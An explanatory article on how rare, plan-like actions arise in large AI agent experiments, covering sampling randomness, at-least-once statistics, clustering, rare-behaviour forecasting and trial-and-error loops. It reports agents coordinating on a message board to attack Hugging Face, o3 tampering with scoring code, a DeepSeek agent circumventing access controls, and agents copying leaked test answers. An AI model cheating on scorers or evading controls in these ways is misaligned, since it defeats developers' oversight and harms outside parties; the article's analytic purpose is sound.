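# Rare events in large AI agent experiments and how they are mistaken for plans

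## Large agent experiments and what their logs leave unclear

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files or use websites until it finishes its task or runs out of time. AI developers test and train agents by starting thousands of copies at once and keeping a record of each. In a collection that large, some records will show an agent doing something nobody asked for, and a few will look like strategy. Whoever finds one has to judge whether the agent followed a plan, drew an unlikely action at random, hit on something after many attempts, or repeated a habit from its training.

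In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that one agent set up a message board inside a shared store of software packages, that about 1,200 agents came to use it, and that about 700 of those joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for METR, writes that separate agents "formed large teams to work together on ambitious cheating strategies", in a passage that Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reprints. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a "major warning shot".

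Eryk Salvaggio read the same investigation and came to nearly the opposite view. He argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that the "1,200 agents" are one model run 1,200 times, and that what they did was "pathfinding through language generation". In a column on the website of her university, VUB, the mathematician Ann Dooms describes the events as trial and error in which the agents could raise their score by undesirable actions that went unnoticed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that people who talk of rogue machines credit them with an autonomy or intent they do not have. Nobody in this dispute denies the attack, but they disagree about what kind of process lay behind it, and the records alone are not enough to settle that.

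### How a model's output becomes a log

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to a program, called a harness or scaffold, that finds commands in the text, runs them and returns the results to the model. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these numbers into probabilities and samples one token from them. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, so raising T makes the software choose something other than the most likely token more often. Suppose that at T = 1 an agent's next action is "run the tests" with probability 60 percent,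 "read the error message" with 30 percent and "list the parent folder" with 10 percent (treating each action as a single token, for simplicity). At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. As T approaches 0, the probability of the first action approaches 100 percent.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 differ, although in theory they should match. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on a test of 500 programming tasks, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, with ten passes through the whole test for each combination. In one combination at temperature 0, the share of tasks solved ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent between passes. Floating-point precision, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences.

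Small differences between runs grow because every token the model writes depends on all the tokens before it. At each step, the model receives the text of the run so far and writes a response, and the environment returns a result that is added to the text. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task and found that the first differing token often came within the first few percent of the text. The runs could then end in quite different solutions. One of their agents solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and only 15.5 percent every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test that uses office software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 in another. Which application an agent opens first can be enough to change the rest of the run.

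Copies of one model behave more alike than the same number of people would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". So when the same odd action appears in many logs, the agents may share a disposition to take it and need not have communicated.

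Here, a run is one attempt by one copy of an agent at one task, from start to stop. A log records the agent's actions during a run, their results and, where the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. A log is good evidence of what the agent wrote, but weaker evidence of what it achieved or how it reached its answers. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends a run by saying it has booked a flight, but confirming this requires checking the database for a reservation. Researchers also disagree about whether a chain of thought reports the computation behind an answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning text in only 20 to 30 percent of cases.

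Even the recorded results of commands can be wrong. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Amazon engineers found an earlier version of their system could report a failed command as successful. Their records do not show how often it did so. An agent that carries on confidently after such a message may look devious to someone who knows that the command failed.

Most of these runs take place in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They range from light containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, to complete virtual machines. An agent's changes to files last for the rest of the run. Sandboxes are seldom completely isolated, because many tasks require outside software, and operators then open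 selected network routes.

The scorer, the program or model that decides whether a run succeeded, comes last. For programming tasks at Amazon, the system applies the agent's code changes in a second sandbox and runs a set of tests there. Scorers also make errors. When Yan and colleagues checked 500 reference solutions, 15 received different verdicts under different execution conditions. In two tasks, a submission with no changes passed the tests.

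### Three kinds of experiment loop

When an experiment needs thousands of runs, developers write a program, called an experiment loop, that starts runs, scores them and starts more. Loops differ in how they use the scores.

In an evaluation, the scores are used only to measure the model, not to change it. The loop runs the model through a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, often several times. In the summer of 2026, a single review by Anthropic covered 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. At DeepSeek, a single evaluation or training job may request as many as 32,000 sandboxes.

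Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The current model attempts tasks, a scorer turns each attempt into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more probable. These stages are then repeated. Amazon uses a variant that compares attempts at the same task. If run i earns reward r_i, its advantage is A_i = (r_i − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that group of attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each passing run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing run about −0.58. In the basic form of this method, every token the model wrote in a run is credited with the run's advantage. A pointless or forbidden step in a passing run therefore becomes more probable, along with the steps that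 solved the task. If such steps keep appearing in passing runs, the model learns to take them habitually.

Training loops are the largest of the three. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training jobs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per job. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, for training and evaluation, and the platform supports more than 380,000 at once. There are fewer runs than sandboxes, because scoring can take a sandbox of its own, but still far more than a team of people could read. Willison (2026), a software blogger who stresses that he knows little about such training in practice, can see how a laboratory might miss "a tiny subset" of agents leaving each other messages.

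In automated research, by contrast, the loop keeps the products of the runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent proposes and makes a change to a program, the program runs for a fixed time, and the loop checks the result. If the result improves, the loop keeps the change; if it gets worse, the loop restores the earlier version. The agent records what happened and starts again. A small loop of this kind, in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), typically runs for 50 to 200 rounds. Its instructions forbid the agent to pause and ask a human whether to go on, and if the agent stops anyway, the software replies "Continue."

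Larger loops use up to a billion tokens. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built one, described in *Stateless Language Agents*, in which an adviser agent assigns experiments to parallel workers. Candidate programs and their scores carry over between sessions, but the agents' conversations do not. The record of such a loop can show a long series of improvements that no single agent had in mind from the start.

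An experiment's size can also be misleading, because some sessions add to the total but give agents few chances to do anything strange. In a rival system that Zhang and colleagues tested, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the loop continued to a billion, and the agents used no tools in 98 percent of its final 1,500 sessions.

### Four explanations for one action

Suppose an agent has to fix a program so it passes a set of tests. Somebody has left the expected answers in an unlocked file in another folder. The log shows the agent opening the file and copying the answers.

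The agent may have found the file through a chance event, an action that comes from random variation in the model's output. In that case, it sampled "list the parent folder", which had a 2 percent probability, then saw the file and opened it. It may also have found the file by trial and error, trying options and keeping what worked without having worked out the whole route beforehand. In that case, it failed at the repair a dozen times, then tried other things, including opening every file it could read, and one of them helped.

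The agent may instead have a learned habit, a pattern of action that training rewarded and that the model repeats in similar situations. In that case, many of its training tasks contained answer files and training rewarded reading them, so the agent now looks for one at the start. The remaining possibility is that the agent had a plan, meaning that before acting it represented a goal (passing without doing the repair) and the steps towards it (finding the answers and copying them), and these then governed what it did.

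A plan can be innocent, such as an agent's plan for an ordinary repair. Scheming is a narrower term for covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer or user did not intend.

A plain misunderstanding can fit more than one category on this list. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents that users reported, discusses a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an aim of its own, or it may have misread its instructions or failed to recall them. A misreading that occurs once in thousands of runs counts as chance, but one that recurs in every similar task looks more like a habit. The study's classifier had instructions to assume ordinary error when uncertain. This guards against false alarms but misses some cases of real strategy, and the problem grows as models become less likely to make simple mistakes.

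The same difficulty arose before AI agents, in the 1970s, when researchers took chimpanzees' strings of hand signs for sentences. Summerfield and colleagues recount that the psychologist Herb Terrace later asked whether the animals had merely learned that a rapid, nearly random series of signs brought food or tickling sooner. That explanation involves trial and error, habit, and perhaps luck in the most quotable examples.

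The explanations can also combine in one run. The agent may go to the folder out of habit and open the right file first by chance. It works out how to use the contents without alerting the scorer only after reading them, and from then on it is following a plan. Someone who reads only the end of the log will probably think the agent planned the whole run.

A single log shows at most that an agent took an action once. It does not show the model's propensity, which is the probability that it acts this way in this kind of situation. The four explanations lead to different expectations about that probability and to different fixes.

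| Explanation | What to expect when the developer repeats the task | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance event | The agent seldom opens the file again | Lock the file, and expect other rare actions as runs multiply |
| Trial and error | It opens the file more often when the task is hard or impossible and the run is long | Repair impossible tasks, limit attempts, let the agent give up |
| Learned habit | It opens the file often wherever the setting resembles training, even when the task is easy | Correct the training tasks and the scorer, then retrain |
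| Plan | It returns to the same end whenever the goal and an opening are present, by another route if necessary | Train against the goal itself, and monitor for other routes |

An agent with a plan and an agent that is merely trying things will both try something else when they meet a locked file, so a second route does not prove that the agent had a plan. Measuring how often the behaviour occurs across repeated runs helps narrow down the explanations, and the model's history narrows them further. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies for the means to search training data for similar incidents and count them, and for tests in which developers remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changes. Both would provide direct evidence about whether the behaviour is a habit learned in training.

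Among critics of the "rogue AI" story, Dooms wants a better reward function and Khlaaf wants basic engineering discipline. Either could be worth having even if Cotra is right about the teamwork, because an action can do the same harm whatever produced it. Huang and colleagues report two failures at DeepSeek that show this. In one, an agent looking for answers tried to get around new access controls, corrupted the file system's records and forced it to shut down. In the other, an agent ran an ordinary text search across the whole machine, which touched a faulty part of the operating system and crashed it. A search command that skipped the system folders would have prevented the crash, but it would not have stopped the agent that was trying to get around the controls.

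## How many runs turn a rare action into an expected one

### The chance of at least one occurrence

Suppose an agent takes an odd action, such as opening the answer file, with probability p in any one run. The probability that it does not take the action in that run is 1 − p. If runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in another, the probability that the action occurs in none of n runs is (1 − p)^n. The probability that it occurs in at least one run is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

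If runs are independent, an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has about a 1 percent chance of happening at least once in 100 runs and a 95 percent chance in 30,000. Somebody who starts a hundred agents will probably never see it, while a company that starts tens of thousands, as OpenAI did in July 2026, should expect to.

| Probability per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 30,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
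|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 63% |

The average number of occurrences is the number of runs, n, times the chance of the action in each run, p. In the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed in the summer of 2026, an action with p = 1 in 10,000 would occur about 14 times on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That model produces one harmful answer a day on average, but some days bring two or three and more than a third bring none. If a billion users ran agents continuously, a scenario described in *Rare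 Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen repeatedly.

Long runs raise the numbers further, because each action is another opportunity. If an agent takes 500 actions in a run and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the odd one, p for the whole run is about 1 in 2,000, and 30,000 runs will contain about 15 cases. (Sequences of several unlikely actions need a different calculation, since each step can change the odds of the next.)

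The formula also assumes that somebody named the action beforehand. Someone browsing logs usually hasn't, and many different actions could strike them as cunning. If there are 1,000 such actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given run, then about 1 run in 1,000 will contain one of them, and 10,000 runs will contain about ten. Someone who finds one of the ten can correctly call that particular action a one-in-a-million event, but they were almost certain to find something like it.

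### What a clean test rules out

The same formula shows what a developer learns from a test in which the action never occurred. The probability that the action never occurs in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n runs without the action would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound on the rate, and they call the shortcut the rule of three. The rule was used first in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

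If an action never appears in 1,000 test runs, the upper bound on its rate is thus 0.3 percent, which would still allow 3,000 occurrences in a million runs. Lower rates are harder to rule out. An action that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs will be absent from about nine in ten 1,000-run tests, but will appear about 100 times in a million runs. At one in 100,000, it will be absent from 99 percent of such tests and still appear about ten times in a million runs.

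A test with no failures is good evidence against common misbehaviour but weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with a 520-prompt benchmark. A model that misbehaves on 1 prompt in 100 has a 0.5 percent chance of completing the benchmark without a failure. That chance rises to 59 percent for a model that misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000, and to 95 percent at 1 in 10,000. To keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5 percent, a tester needs about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 prompts respectively for these three rates.

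The rate of an action can't be estimated precisely from a single occurrence. One case in 10,000 runs is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate from about 1 in 395,000 to about 1 in 1,800. Someone who finds one striking log and reports that the model "does this once in 10,000 runs" could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

These bounds apply to a single named action in runs that start afresh. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that ten failures at each of four steps can provide assurance about 169 later attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but about only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

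Developers need another method for failures that nobody has thought of yet. In statistics, the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to a species not seen so far as the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. By analogy, if eight kinds of failure each occurred once in 1,000 runs, the next run has about a 0.8 percent chance of showing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer looks at it. Ordinary bounds assume that the developer fixed the size of the test in advance, but developers tend to check as they go and stop when the number looks good enough. On logs of real coding agents, the new bound was tighter than ones based directly on Good-Turing.

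### Why runs are not independent

So far we have assumed that every run has the same p and that runs are independent. In practice, rare events come in clusters because runs share a model, usually a prompt, and often an environment. A misleading error message or an unlocked file affects every run that encounters it. Runs also make the same choices when they are free to choose differently, as they did with branch names in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

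Suppose an experiment runs each of 1,000 tasks 100 times, and an odd action occurs in 100 of the 100,000 runs, an average rate of 1 in 1,000. If every task carries the same small risk, the 100 events fall on about 95 different tasks, nearly always once per task. If instead one task has a broken scorer that every run exploits and the other 999 work properly, all 100 events come from that task. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the average alone, although the developer should worry about the model's general disposition in the first case and start by repairing the task in the second.

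Clustering also makes a small test less reliable. Suppose the developer first tries 50 of the tasks, with 20 runs on each. If the risk is spread evenly, these 1,000 runs have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one event. If one broken task causes all the events, the test has a 5 percent chance of including that task and otherwise finds nothing. When the test includes it, the developer sees 20 events and estimates a rate of 2 percent, which is 20 times too high.

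METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated, for instance by tampering with the scoring code, in 0.7 percent of runs across a large suite of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in a different suite, about AI research, and on one task there o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common in the research suite because o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider cheating. METR adds that harder tasks or different software around the model could also explain the gap.

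Survey statisticians use a rough correction for clustering. Suppose each task has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Then n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With 20 runs per task and ρ = 1, the 1,000 runs above are equivalent to 50 independent runs, one for each task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of research-assistant tasks. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. At 0.30, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to about 150 independent runs. These measurements are for correct answers, and rare misbehaviour may cluster more or less than correct answers do. Kaur also warns that the correction is only approximate and recommends modelling the clustering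 itself to get a formal bound.

The choice of denominator can hide clustering. In an example that Kaur takes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The document reports that about half the responses to one of the four prompts went wrong, but it does not give the total number of bad responses. The share of responses that were bad, which is the rate users would encounter, is therefore unknown.

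A shared cause can also make calculations about a single agent wrong. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a two-step task in which every attempt at either step succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails otherwise. If the condition holds 1 time in 100, both steps succeed 1 time in 100, because the same condition decides both. Multiplying the steps' separate 1-in-100 success rates would wrongly give 1 in 10,000, because that treats the steps as independent.

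Runs are even less independent when copies of the agent can communicate. Once one agent posts a way around a restriction where others can read it, the others no longer need to find it by luck, so hundreds of logs may trace back to one discovery. In training, the per-run probability p also changes from one round to the next.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

If risk varies so much from one input to another, a developer can learn more by measuring it for each input than by counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They studied single requests to a chat model, which they call queries. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. Many queries that seem not to produce the behaviour have a small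 probability of doing so, and recording only "no failure" leaves out how large that probability is.

With a probability p_i for each query, the at-least-once formula becomes 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). The largest p_i often dominate the result, so the method concentrates on them. It has four steps:

1. Take a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
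2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, and convert that score back into a probability.

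The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum score approaches one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000. Between the worst 1 percent of queries and the worst 0.1 percent, −log p therefore falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −log p by a quarter of its remaining value. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 0.6 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 2 percent, although the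 highest probability in the test was only 0.1 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They ran the method on small subsets and compared the results with the larger sets. For the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for their method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they reassure the developer.

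They also used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad response among 10,000 to 500,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. The chance of at least one bad response could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one, as the at-least-once formula predicts.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate that without sampling any responses. In a smaller test with sampled responses, the average error in the worst-query forecast fell to 0.17 powers of ten. In experiments closer to the subject of strategic agents, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying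 itself elsewhere. The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative. They acknowledge that picking an option in an invented scenario is still quite different from taking an action in a long run.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000.

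OpenAI's comparison of predictions with real use showed more clearly how much the assumption of unchanged conditions matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, or 21 times as many. Differences between the test software and the live product caused most of the large errors. They estimate that with a faithful copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Their method does not extrapolate to events rarer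 than those it samples, so a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### Measuring a small probability with fewer samples

Forecasts of this kind need the probability that each query produces the rare response, and sampling until one appears takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one response per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

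Importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events, reduces the number of samples needed. Researchers draw responses from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original writes response x, and q(x) the probability that the copy does, each harmful response counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the copy once in five. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 100 are harmful. If each is 2,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original, each counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. 500 samples from the original would most likely have included no harmful responses.

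Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by changing the model's internal activity as it writes, for example by weakening a pattern associated with refusing. If the change is too strong, the copy misbehaves in ways the original hardly ever would, and a few responses with large weights make the estimate erratic. They therefore blend the copy with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

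The results matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest behaviour because it relied on 10,000 ordinary samples, which contain a 1-in-10,000 response only once on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise, and they left out requests for which the ordinary samples showed no harmful response. Some of their estimates, down to 5 in a trillion, are far too low for 10,000 samples to check.

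Grok-3, a model from xAI, then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, which gave 7,725 queries. Ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst of the 25 wordings. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore get a result that depends on how the request happened to be phrased.

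To see whether some queries could predict the risk of others, they split the 7,725 queries at random, using 30 percent for estimation and the other 70 percent to stand in for later use. If a fraction F of the first group has a risk below some threshold, at least one of n new queries should exceed that threshold with probability 1 − F^n. This is the formula from the start of the section, with queries in place of runs. If 1 percent of the first group is above the threshold, 100 new queries include at least one above it with probability 63 percent. The predictions agreed well with the second group, but the test was fairly easy because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The method also cannot predict risks higher than any in the first group, whereas the fitted line of Jones and colleagues can.

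Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of what counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that samples from the original model instead of an altered copy, and repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written responses that seem to be heading for the rare event. p remains much harder to measure for an agent that works for hours, because every sample is a whole run.

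### What a low probability leaves open

None of these calculations depends on where p comes from. An action that occurs in one run in 10,000 may result from an unlikely token that any run could have drawn, a habit that one unusual task in 10,000 always triggers, or a plan that the agent forms whenever it sees an equally rare opportunity. In each case, 30,000 runs would contain about three occurrences. The number of runs explains why somebody found such a log, but not what produced the action. Rarity does not prove that the action was an accident either, since a 2026 study, *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, found that models can act at a chosen low rate.

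## How trial and error produces sequences that look planned

The number of runs can explain why one odd action turns up somewhere, but many alarming logs contain several actions in a sensible order. For example, an agent lists a folder, opens a settings file there, learns from it where the tests are stored, and continues until it has the answers. An agent can complete a sequence like this without knowing in advance where it is going, as long as it can try again and keep what works. Luck would be a poor explanation if the agent had to guess every step correctly at the first attempt.

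### Six steps, with and without retries

Suppose a route has six steps, and at each step an agent has a 5 percent chance of choosing an action that works. If one wrong choice ends the run, the probability of completing the route is 0.05^6, or 1 in 64 million. In 30,000 runs, the expected number of successes is about 0.0005. A company would have to repeat the experiment more than 2,000 times to expect one success.

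If the agent can try each step up to 50 times and keeps its progress, the at-least-once formula gives it a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92.3 percent, of getting past any one step. It completes all six steps with probability 0.923^6, or about 62 percent.

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all six | Expected successes in 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
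| 1 | 5% | 1 in 64 million | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.4% | 125 |
| 20 | 64% | 7% | 2,100 |
| 50 | 92% | 62% | 18,600 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 96% | 29,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping progress. An agent that keeps its progress and has no limit on attempts needs an average of 20 attempts per step, or 120 for the whole six-step route. If each wrong choice sent it back to the beginning, it would have to start the route about 64 million (20^6) times.

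Richard Dawkins used similar arithmetic in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to answer the objection that chance cannot produce a complex organism. A computer typing 28 random characters has about a 1 in 10^40 chance of producing a given line of Shakespeare. Dawkins wrote a program that started with random characters, copied them repeatedly with occasional errors, and kept the copy closest to the target as the starting point for the next round. It reached the line in 43 rounds. Dawkins warned that evolution, unlike the program, has no fixed target. An agent's scorer sets which final result counts as success, but nobody has to specify the steps that lead to it.

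The agent has to be able to tell after each step whether it worked. Software usually shows this with an error message, a new file or a higher score. If the first five steps had no visible effect and only the sixth revealed success, the agent would not know which steps to keep, and its chances would again be tiny. A long sequence of correct actions without any feedback is therefore much harder to explain by trial and error than the same sequence with an error message after every wrong action.

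The order of the steps is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because the task often imposes that order. If an agent can find the second folder only by reading a file in the first, it will visit them in that order in every successful run.

In practice, the chance of success varies from one attempt to the next, unlike in the calculation. An error message that names the missing file can raise the next attempt's chance far above 5 percent. Agents also sometimes repeat a command that has just failed, and 50 such attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. In the average case above, the complete log would contain 114 failed attempts and six successful ones. A summary that lists only the six successful attempts would read like the execution of a plan.

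### Picking the best of many runs

The attempts can also be spread over separate runs. Researchers measure the benefit with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), gives the usual way to estimate it. If c of n attempts succeeded, then pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@5 is 78 percent.

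*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts helped the models of the time. On a set of real programming problems, an open model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt per problem and 56 percent with 250. The best system that made a single attempt solved 43 percent. Later models do much better on the first attempt, but developers still use repeated sampling on problems that a model seldom solves.

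The gains came slowly and steadily, over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But a benchmark mixes easy problems with some on which each attempt has only a tiny chance of success, so first solutions to these harder problems keep appearing long after the easy ones have been solved.

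Somebody then has to pick out the successful attempt. Brown and colleagues could use every gain from extra attempts when tests could check the answers, but the results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts when they relied on a majority vote or another model's judgement.

Selection can also hide trial and error. Suppose an agent has an even chance of choosing correctly at each of six steps and gets one attempt at each. On average, one run in 64 will be flawless, so 300 runs will contain about five flawless ones. A developer who keeps only the best run will have a log of six correct choices with no sign of trial and error, because the errors are in the logs of the roughly 295 flawed runs. Such a log is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the reader knows how many runs there were and how the developer chose this one.

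### Loops that keep and alter programs

An experiment loop can combine repeated sampling with accumulation by starting each new attempt from the best earlier ones. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues published in late 2023, is the model for many later systems. It works on problems where a computer can score a program automatically, and repeats four steps:

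1. Pick two programs from a store of earlier ones, favouring high scores.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new program and score it.
4. Add it to the store if it works.

The store holds programs in several separate groups. From time to time the loop empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from one of the others, to keep the search from settling too early on one idea. On a problem in combinatorics, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, improving on the previous best known solution of 496. At each step the language model received only a couple of programs, not the whole history, and wrote another.

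AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended the method from short functions to whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report that it needed thousands of samples from a language model, compared with millions for FunSearch, and that it benefited from stronger models, unlike FunSearch. In September 2025, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had used about 150 samples to beat the best known solution to a circle-packing problem. In the systems of 2026 described earlier, the proposer is often a complete agent that runs its own experiments before submitting a program.

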